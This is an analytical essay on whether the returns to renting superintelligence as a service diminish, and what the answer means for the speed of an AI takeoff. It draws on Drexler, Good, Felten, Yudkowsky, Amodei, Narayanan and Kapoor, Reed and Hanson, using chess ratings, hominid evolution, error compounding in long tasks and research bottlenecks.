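# Whether returns to superintelligence sold as a service diminish, and what that means for takeoff speed

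## What superintelligence as a service is, and four meanings of diminishing returns

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence as a service means selling that ability by the task or by metered use, much as companies already rent out computing power. The service could run on one very general model or many specialised ones.

Suppose a small engineering firm rents superintelligence as a service. The system checks the firm's drawings, drafts its contracts and writes its software better than any specialist the firm could hire. A year later the provider releases an improved version, and the firm hardly notices, because its drawings were already right and its next building is waiting on the planning office. If most customers are in that position, they will benefit less and less from further intelligence. But their experience is weak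 evidence about how fast AI will advance, because the AI company is also a customer of its own service. If it uses the improved version for AI research, the speed of AI's rise depends on how much the improvement helps with that research.

### Drexler's service model

*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), gives the fullest account of advanced AI as a collection of services, an idea Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* on the forum LessWrong adds that the results, resources and time are all bounded. Drexler's standard example is translation, in which the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. A system might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology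 to translate well, and might end up better than any human translator, but it would use all that knowledge to translate the text it was given.

Drexler treats AI research as one more set of tasks of this kind. He assumes that advances in AI let people automate and speed up human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks, so advances in AI will let people automate and speed those up too. They include designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Drexler cites programs from 2017 that searched for better architectures and training rules, but he grants that people would still have to define the search spaces for some time.

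In Drexler's picture, one service proposes a design, another trains it, another tests it, and the result is a new version that is itself a fixed piece of software. Recursive improvement is then "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents", whereas in the older picture a single agent rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting, and so outstrips its makers. Self-driving cars show the same pattern on a small scale. The cars gather millions of miles of experience a day, a central development process learns from the pooled data, and the cars receive an upgrade. The whole arrangement is general because it can produce new services on request. Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), therefore remark that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence, a single system with the full range of human abilities).

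All this is compatible with fast progress. Drexler calls automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and sees no obvious limit to the pace. Whether selling AI in many pieces slows progress is a separate dispute. Much of that dispute concerns the economist Robin Hanson's argument about how "lumpy" AI progress is.

The phrase "superintelligence as a service" is loose shorthand with no agreed source. Drexler wrote of "superintelligent-level AI services" and noted that cloud companies were promoting "AI as a service". A Lifeboat Foundation headline, *Superintelligence as a Service is Coming and It Can Be Safe AGI*, combined the two phrases. Later writers use similar terms with somewhat different meanings. The newsletter article *Your next utility bill?* (2026) uses "Intelligence-as-a-Service" to describe the hope of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that people will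 buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced systems that are problem-oriented and tend to be domain-specific, which is closer to Drexler's idea.

### Four returns

A marginal return is what one more unit of an input adds to the result. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people ask about the marginal returns to intelligence as economists ask about those to labour or land. For example, if an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Planes are the bottleneck, a necessary input that has not grown with the others. This idea is harder to apply to AI because "more intelligence" can mean at least four things.

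The return to quality is the gain from putting a more capable system on the same task, and its size depends on the task. If a tourist photographs a menu to find out which dish contains peanuts, a decent translation program can tell them, and the best translator alive could only improve the wording. But if the two translated a volume of poems, most of the value to a reader would come from what the best translator does better.

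The return to quantity is the gain from running more copies, or running them for longer. Two painters finish a house in about half the time that one needs, but twenty don't finish it in a twentieth of the time, because they get in each other's way and the second coat has to wait for the first to dry.

The return to research measures how much work on better tools and methods speeds up further work. For example, a cook might spend spare hours rearranging the kitchen, and each improvement frees more hours for rearranging. For AI, this return is usually written as *r*, the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If the cook's speed doubles when total rearranging time goes from 10 hours to 20, *r* is 1. If it doesn't double until hour 40, effort has doubled twice while speed has doubled once, so *r* is one half. In the simplest growth models, progress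 accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

The return to the seller is the extra revenue or profit that a better or cheaper service brings its provider. If a bakery improves its bread and a competitor copies the recipe within a month, neither can charge more for a loaf, but their customers still get better bread.

Confusing these meanings leads to mistakes. In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei speaks of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubts that a "Machine God" would do much better on certain problems than "100 million geniuses". He has in mind problems like developing medicines, where somebody has to run the experiments and satisfy the regulator. His claim is about the return to quality in one kind of work when quantity is already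 enormous. It could be right whether the 100 million geniuses would improve AI quickly or slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), between systems that are merely faster than a human mind, systems made of very many smaller minds, and systems that are qualitatively smarter.

### Per unit, per doubling, and ceilings

Even once the input is specified, "diminishing" can refer to the gain from each added unit or the gain from each doubling. Altman writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 units of computing to 101 adds about 1.4% as much as going from 1 to 2, but every doubling adds the same amount, for as long as anyone can afford to double. A sceptic can therefore call the returns diminishing while Altman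 calls the gains continuous and predictable, though both are describing the same curve. The practical effect depends on whether the input grows by addition or by multiplication.

The table gives four invented curves. On each curve, every further unit of input adds less than the one before, but the effect of doubling the input is quite different from curve to curve.

| Result as a function of input $x$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=4$ | $x=8$ | $x=16$ | Gain per doubling | Ceiling |
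|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 | rises | none |
| $\log_2 x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | constant | none |
| $\sqrt{\log_2 x}$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | falls | none |
| $1-1/x$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | falls | 1 |

Only the last curve has a hard ceiling. The one above it flattens by any ordinary standard but still passes every finite level eventually, although the input required becomes absurdly large. Ceilings do exist, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, both of which Amodei mentions, but their existence doesn't show how far away they are.

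Altman also claims that the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential", which would more than cancel the logarithm. If $x$ is the resources spent, intelligence is $\log_2 x$, and value is $2^{k \log_2 x}$, then value is $x^k$, and with $k = 1$ the returns in value do not diminish. Super-exponential growth would eventually exceed any such power. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim about value, which comes from a seller of the product and has no measurement to support it. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so the same history can show accelerating progress on one scale and slowing progress on another. Hours saved and errors avoided are less exciting measures, but they are harder to distort by choosing a scale.

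People tend to conflate several objections to a fast takeoff, and these also differ in whether they predict a falling return or a ceiling. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, lists three in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Algorithms may have an inherent limit that makes the next large gain impossible. Ideas may get harder to find so quickly that a huge automated workforce only keeps progress at its present pace. Or the workforce may produce a burst of progress that then fades. Aschenbrenner thinks none of the three is likely to prevent a fast takeoff, but evidence against one may not count against the others.

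### Good's argument and the step that needs returns

The classic argument for a very rapid rise in machine intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

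Good's premises can be true without an intelligence explosion following. If a machine of ability 1 designs a successor half a unit better, which designs one a quarter of a unit better, and so on, every machine improves on its maker, as Good supposed, but ability never reaches 2. If instead every gain is the same size but each design job takes twice as long as the last, ability grows only with the logarithm of time. Good's conclusion holds only if the return to research doesn't fall too fast and the generation time (the time from one system to the better system it helps to build) doesn't grow too much. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't argue for either condition there.

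Good was optimistic about the return to one doubling of spending on machine intelligence. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce new human brains more easily by having children. Good conceded that a machine of only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would buy ultraintelligence.

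Good also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth perhaps a million times as much, though he warned that the value could be negative. Keynes collected a tiny part of the value attributed to him. The builder of an ultraintelligent machine might collect no larger a share, and would then earn a poor return even if the machine were immensely valuable to everyone else.

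### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them. A workable convention is to call a takeoff fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or more, but authors disagree on both the numbers and what they are timing. Bostrom, in definitions collected by the research group AI Impacts, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

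Some authors measure takeoff by the time between two levels of AI capability. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" requires both AI that is good enough for the tasks and enough computing to run a replacement for everyone who does them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses milestones that run from the full automation of coding to AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

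Others define takeoff speed by economic growth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. AI Impacts examined estimates of past world output and found that before output first doubled within a given period, it had nearly always doubled over a period four times as long. The apparent exceptions are from before 3000 BC.

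AI's capabilities and its economic impact can take off at different speeds. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually for years but has no major effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative, and output then leaps. The reverse is just as possible: AI could surpass human experts within a few months while factories, clinical trials and building permits hold output back. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impact. Speed is also different from smoothness. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, points out that very rapid progress can still follow a predictable curve, and slow progress can contain sudden jumps.

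### What is on sale in late 2026

In late 2026 anyone with a payment card can rent a general-purpose model by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) or by monthly subscription, and can have it work as an agent on tasks that take hours. The market looks less specialised than Drexler's report suggested, since one model translates, programs and drafts contracts. Some of these systems outdo experts at particular tasks, but no product on sale far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the question can still be studied by observation. Providers sell stronger and weaker models side by side, so a customer can compare them on the same job to see the return to quality, or run ten agents instead of one to see the return to quantity. Prices and revenues are evidence about the return to the seller, and in early 2025 Altman estimated that the cost of using a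 given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year. The return to research is harder to see from outside, because AI companies hold most of the records and publish only some of them. The returns to systems well beyond the best human experts across the board cannot yet be observed, only extrapolated from existing trends.

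## Arguments about how much more intelligence can achieve

Arguments about what a system far beyond the best human experts would achieve start from observable evidence, such as chess programs, the fossil record, and the accuracy of forecasts. Some address whether intelligence itself gets harder to raise, and others address whether having more of it brings further benefits.

### Chess and the logarithm

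In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used the history of computer chess to question Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%. The best programs' ratings had risen nearly linearly for more than thirty years, by roughly 50 points a year, even though computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially.

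Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine would then improve on itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its own intelligence $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dT} \propto \log I$$

Over long periods $I$ grows like $T \log T$, barely faster than a straight line. Between time 1,000 and time 1,000,000, intelligence rises about 2,000-fold, compared with 1,000-fold under steady growth with no feedback. Whether machine design works like this is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. Felten, who has studied the subject, finds this picture very plausible, but he grants that nobody knows and concludes only that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the growth assumptions lack support, and that the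 best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't supply it.

Chess programs passed every human player despite logarithmic returns to computing. The US Chess Federation's skill classes are 200 points wide, so a program that gains 50 points a year climbs one class every four years, and its progress need not stop at the top of the human range. A program beat the world champion in 1997. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists chess, Go and protein folding as fields in which AI has vastly surpassed people. Logarithmic returns therefore do not guarantee that machines will stay near the human level.

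This reply only partly answers Felten. Chess programs improved steadily because chip makers kept giving them exponentially more computing power and programmers kept finding better algorithms. Felten is asking about a machine that has to generate its own growth. The chess record is not much help there, because no chess program had to design its own next chip.

Growth depends more on whether discoveries add to a program's computing or multiply it. Let a program's skill be $s = \ln c$, where $c$ is its effective computing (raw computing power times the efficiency of its algorithms). If a machine of skill $s$ does research that adds to $c$ in proportion to $s$, then $dc/dt = \ln c$, which is Felten's equation with $c$ in place of $I$. If the research instead raises $c$ by a *percentage* proportional to $s$, then $dc/dt = s \cdot c$, which works out to $ds/dt = s$, and skill grows exponentially.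 Skill is the same chess-like logarithm of computing in both cases. A trick that halves the computing a program needs is a percentage gain, since it saves more on a bigger computer, and many improvements to algorithms are like that. But each further percentage may be harder to find than the last, and the chess ratings can't show whether it is.

Felten's follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), argues that chess ratings have a ceiling because nobody can play better than perfectly. Research by Ken Regan estimated that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3600. Stockfish was then at around 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, so Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years. On those figures, AlphaZero would already score 36% against a perfect player.

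Chess has a ceiling, but the best humans turned out to be far below it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander uses handicaps to compare chess programs with people. When programs first beat the human champion, a one-pawn advantage for the human was enough to reverse the result. The programs' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. The third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two, but Alexander thinks it's too early to call this a plateau.

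### Brains, evolution and a chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) makes the fullest case that returns need not fall quickly. He examines the "return on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves itself by using the improvements it has already made.

He first sets out the pessimistic view, which he calls an intelligence fizzle. If an amount of work $w$ yields an improvement of $\log(w)$, reinvesting that improvement yields $\log(w + \log(w))$. With $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, reinvesting raises the improvement from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. In that case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, so nobody would build them.

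Yudkowsky compares the possible outcomes of AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where growth depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at $k = 1.0006$, and its output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and this slowed the growth. With the same $k$ from immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each generation takes as much as on the return from each one. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would grow slowly, like the Chicago reactor. Yudkowsky expects something closer to the faster case, with large gains from better software and from computing that an AI can rent at short notice.

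Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. On his rough dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second interval should be far longer than the first. He acknowledges that these are three convenient names and that nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large. He therefore falls back on the overall record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, which seems to him to show linear or slightly faster progress.

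Yudkowsky's second argument is about brain size. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so going from apes to people did not take exponentially more hardware. He also considers why brains grew at all. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Hominid brains grew instead, and he infers that better "algorithms" in the brain raised the value of having more brain to run them on.

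Yudkowsky uses population genetics to answer the possible objection that much stronger selection for intelligence hid a falling return. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ has about a $2s$ chance of spreading to everyone in a population of size $N$, and takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to spread. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 2,300 generations, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and needs about 23,000. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate people from chimpanzees, so if the benefit per mutation had fallen very far, evolution would have nearly stopped.

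This is decent evidence against the claim that intelligence always requires exponentially more of everything, but it's weaker evidence about AI. Natural selection rewards having surviving children, and Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates could have disproportionately rewarded small differences in cleverness. He also concedes that brains don't seem to have been growing recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people have large heads without their mothers having died in childbirth, so the birth canal can't fully explain the limit on brain size. Either the fitness return on thinking or the cognitive return on brain size may have levelled off at about the human level, and the question about superintelligence concerns returns above that level.

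Modern AI doesn't fit the brain-size argument very well either. If Altman is right that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, AI developers need exponentially more resources for steady gains. Yudkowsky thought hominid history was evidence against that pattern. Better algorithms have offset much of the increase in resources, as they did in his account of the brain.

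Another difficulty is that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may come from speech and writing, which let knowledge build up across generations. This was a one-time gain that more intelligence couldn't repeat. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only just past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since speech is a slow way to share a skill and AI systems could copy skills from one another exactly. He points to the printing press, which came long after writing and still seems to have had enormous returns. But nobody knows whether going from speech to exact copying would matter as much as gaining speech did, and the history of one species isn't enough to settle the question.

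Yudkowsky also gives reasons, independent of the fossil record, to think minds can improve beyond the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having something like a hundred trillion synapses. He thinks brains that evolved for other purposes are unlikely to be the best possible machines for designing software, and he knows of no reason why improving a mind should suddenly get much harder just past the human level. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, uses the term "ample headroom" for the assumption behind many such arguments that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in virtually all domains. But even if a mind can improve a great deal, many of the tasks it works on could leave very little room for better performance.

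### Tasks with little room at the top

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in many areas. Many outcomes depend partly on chance, so even the best possible predictor would make some errors, which they call the irreducible error. They consider chess an exception because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which people do slowly. They also make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

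Chaotic systems show how a ceiling like this can arise. If small errors in a system double every day, measuring its starting state a thousand times more precisely extends useful predictions by about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends them by about twenty. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. It is harder to say whether elections and wars are like that. Polls, budgets and local newspapers already contain much of what determines an election, but no human forecaster has time to read them all.

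By July 2026 AI systems had caught up, or nearly caught up, with the best human forecasters. On a scale used by the forecasting site Metaculus, Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 and top professional forecasters at about 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. People took the first two places in the spring tournament and an AI came third, but with only about fifty questions, luck could easily have changed that order. Alexander concludes that the best systems were perhaps slightly better in finance and the best people slightly better elsewhere. These results fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and a trend in which AI soon clearly surpasses people, since the two views differ only about what happens next. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, already counts their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false.

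Alexander's second post tries to estimate how much better forecasting can get. The case that it is already near its limit comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make matches unpredictable, with salary caps, drafts and symmetrical pitches. In the sports data, the markets improved on blind guessing by about 0.04 on the Brier scale, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improve on guessing by 0.13, about three times as much as the sports results would suggest was possible.

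Alexander uses three analogies to estimate the ceiling itself. If the best possible AI beats the best people by as much as markets beat the simple models, it would score 56 on the Metaculus scale, where the world's best human team scores between 40 and 50. If it beats that team by as much as the team beats ordinary professionals, it would score 65. If its advantage is like the one in chess, it would score 85. He estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, these three forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that this is rough arithmetic, and the analogies could all be wrong. But the best possible forecaster would be very unsure about most things even under the most generous analogy.

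Being right 54% of the time instead of 50% is probably a small gain for a family deciding once whether to move house, but it is worth much more to a trader who can make hundreds of bets a week. One startup's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That success probably owed more to quantity than to quality, because the system could look for mispriced bets all day and nobody else had the time. The startup's founder doesn't expect to repeat it. The easy profits are gone, and similar systems now compete for what is left.

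Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. This part of their argument is hard to test, because people who can consult the AI can always match it by agreeing with it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a human partner in a chess team more or less has to do this. Matching the AI this way shows only that people can use it, not how much a better system would add.

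### Small errors in long jobs

Even near a ceiling, a small gain can matter a great deal if a job has many steps. Suppose a contractor's AI makes a mistake on 4% of steps, and later versions cut this to 2% and then 1%. Over 100 steps, the first improvement removes two errors on average and the second removes one, so by that measure returns are diminishing. But if any single error ruins the job, and errors are independent, the first version's chance of success is $0.96^{100}$, or about 2%. The chance rises to 13% for the second version and 37% for the third, so the second improvement adds about twice as much to the chance of success as the first.

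| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Longest job with an even chance of success | Chance of finishing 100 steps if checks catch 9 errors in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 17 steps | 67% |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps | 82% |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 95% |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps | 98% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the general rule. If a system gets each step right with probability $p$, the longest job it can finish with probability $s$ is about

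$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When errors are rare, halving the error rate on each step roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues use this rule to interpret the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of software task leading models could finish with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. That doubling is consistent with ever smaller gains in accuracy on each step, so someone who looks only at tests of short questions could easily think that progress was running out.

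The table also shows that the gains eventually shrink again for a job of fixed length, because the chance of success can't go above 100%. Going from 0.5% errors to 0.25% adds 17 points, less than the halving before it. The gains continue only if customers have longer jobs to give. The last column assumes that a test or a reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes and that fixing them is cheap. With such checks, even the worst model usually finishes the job, and each improvement adds less than the one before. A customer with good checks may therefore see diminishing returns from the same series of models that gives rising returns to a customer without them.

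Many jobs consist of separate tasks rather than a chain, so one mistake doesn't spoil the rest. If the AI sorts 100 holiday photographs, the three versions get 96, 98 and 99 right. Felten considers tasks of this kind, such as image and face recognition, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. The usual measure for them is the share of examples a system gets wrong.

Sinha and colleagues designed their test so that reasoning and knowledge wouldn't matter. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, a 32-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, that chance wouldn't have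 fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink, though each model family had at most four sizes to compare.

The errors were also not independent. When the experimenters planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Making the model bigger didn't fix this, but letting it reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The simple formula is therefore a poor guide to any particular model, but it still correctly implies that accuracy on one step is a bad measure of what a system can finish.

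### Waiting on the world

Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and on what timescale. The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five things that can hold intelligence back. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many shortcuts. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible, such as unstirring a pudding.

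These limits can end the returns to faster thinking without ending the returns to better thinking. Imagine a medicine that takes ten years to develop, two of them spent thinking and eight on experiments that take a year each and must run in order. A researcher who thinks instantly would still need eight years. But a researcher with better judgement might need only four of the eight experiments, which would save four more years.

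Amodei thinks biology is full of opportunities of the second sort. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He believes such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often started small, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint.

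This is suggestive, but histories of discovery mostly record the ideas that worked. Even if a hundred equally clever people had tried other ideas and failed, the successes would still look in hindsight like things someone could have seen sooner.

Greater intelligence can also reduce some bottlenecks. A smarter system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help redesign clinical trials. Amodei expects bottlenecks to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He expects it to overcome many of them over time, but never physical laws. Diminishing returns, as he uses the phrase, would therefore rule out curing every disease in a week, but might still allow decades of biological progress in a few years.

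Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably keep getting smarter quickly, but that factors other than intelligence will limit its effect on the world. Readers discuss the footnote in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, where one commenter doubts that anyone could be confident there is no way around the bottlenecks. That seems a fair objection to a hard limit, but it doesn't show that getting around the bottlenecks would be quick. AI research is less exposed to some of these limits than medicine, because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. They do need computing power, though, and Amodei lists hardware among the things that take a minimum amount of time that can't be reduced.

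### Practice on real problems

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI companies may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they practise and that a data centre cut off from the economy has too few real problems to practise on, so researchers there could raise test scores indefinitely and still produce something that fails outside it.

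For most kinds of work, the internet holds descriptions and advice but few records of anyone doing the job. This is easy to miss because programming is an exception. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, and it is easy to check whether a program runs. Reed compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game Dominion, where a model can write persuasive strategy advice and still play rather badly.

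Reed responds to several arguments for a fast takeoff. Future systems might learn much more from each example, but this doesn't help where there are no examples. They might practise in simulations, but someone has to check the simulation against reality. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test, and programming is where checking is easiest. Checking a simulated market is harder, because what customers want may not be settled until somebody offers them a product. AIs in the data centre might also invent a system that learns any new job within days of arriving, but Reed asks how its makers could recognise such a learner without a wide range of real jobs to try it on.

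The last answer seems weaker than the others. Developers can hold back languages, games, scientific fields and pieces of software from training, then measure how fast a system learns them. These problems are real and varied, though none involves closing a business deal. Similarly, a new employee who has never seen the company's accounts is often useful within a month. Reed may still be right that learning in a data centre transfers badly to negotiation or war, but that is a claim about how far skills generalise, and he describes part of his case as a guess.

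Forecasting is a partial test of Reed's view. It draws on politics, economics and common sense, and general-purpose models with fairly simple additions have come close to the best human forecasters. But forecasters get a steady supply of real outcomes to learn from, so Reed could count this as an example of practice working. Self-driving cars support his view more clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cars improved through the same loop of practice and correction as AlphaZero, but over more than two decades rather than hours, because the risk of crashes limits how fast developers can let a car learn from its mistakes.

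Reed's argument mostly leaves open the possibility of fast progress through AI research. This research consists largely of code and experiments with measurable results, so it is among the best areas for AI to practise in, and the return to it could stay high while other abilities lag. For those other abilities, a company that sells AI has an advantage over one that keeps it in a data centre. When an engineering firm rents a system to check its drawings, for example, the provider may learn which beams the inspector rejected, if the firm shares that information. Broad ability would then grow roughly as fast as customers adopt the service and let the provider learn from the results.

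## Does selling AI as many services slow its rise?

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to advance through many small improvements by many teams. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), he calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large packages. A team that made one of these large advances might jump far ahead of its rivals, and Hanson sees this as the main reason to expect a single AI system to dominate. He doubts that a team will get so far ahead, because studies of innovation usually find that most of the value comes from many small advances.

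Smaller steps make a big lead less likely, but they don't necessarily slow progress. Suppose two equally good teams each expect to make their AI about a thousand times more efficient this year, through discoveries that arrive at random. If each discovery doubles efficiency, a team expects ten of them, and luck could easily make one team's AI 20 times as efficient as the other's. If each discovery adds 0.7%, a team expects a thousand, and similar luck would make one team's AI only about 1.4 times as efficient. Either way, AI improves about a thousandfold in a year. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he doesn't expect it to come from one place.

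Yudkowsky offered DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress comes in lumps, because the program discarded everything people knew about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often they happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations, which follow nearly the same pattern in most research fields. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should take an unusually large share of its citations. He later conceded that the test would fail if citations reflect only a paper's rank within its field, since every field would then look alike.

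Small innovations can still lead to a sudden jump in what a technology can do. A commenter gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which took many small improvements. None produced an explosion by itself, but together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson still considers both very lumpy advances and technologies that broadly improve abilities rare. A reader answered that the two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would progress quickly. This is a reasonable worry about Hanson's evidence, which comes from past inventions that did little inventing themselves.

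### Small tasks and large firms

Drexler's argument is about the size of tasks. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson points out that the size of tasks differs from the size of innovations. Tasks are lumpy if splitting them among separate services would be much less efficient than having one service do them all. For example, a smartphone does dozens of jobs in one device but got better through thousands of small improvements, while penicillin was one big discovery that did one job.

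Hanson compares the size of AI services to the size of companies. Most scholars today reject Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies, because a company does better to buy what it needs from others unless the work requires close coordination or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson thinks similar pressures will keep many AI services separate, and that AI researchers are too quick to assume that AI will be unified.

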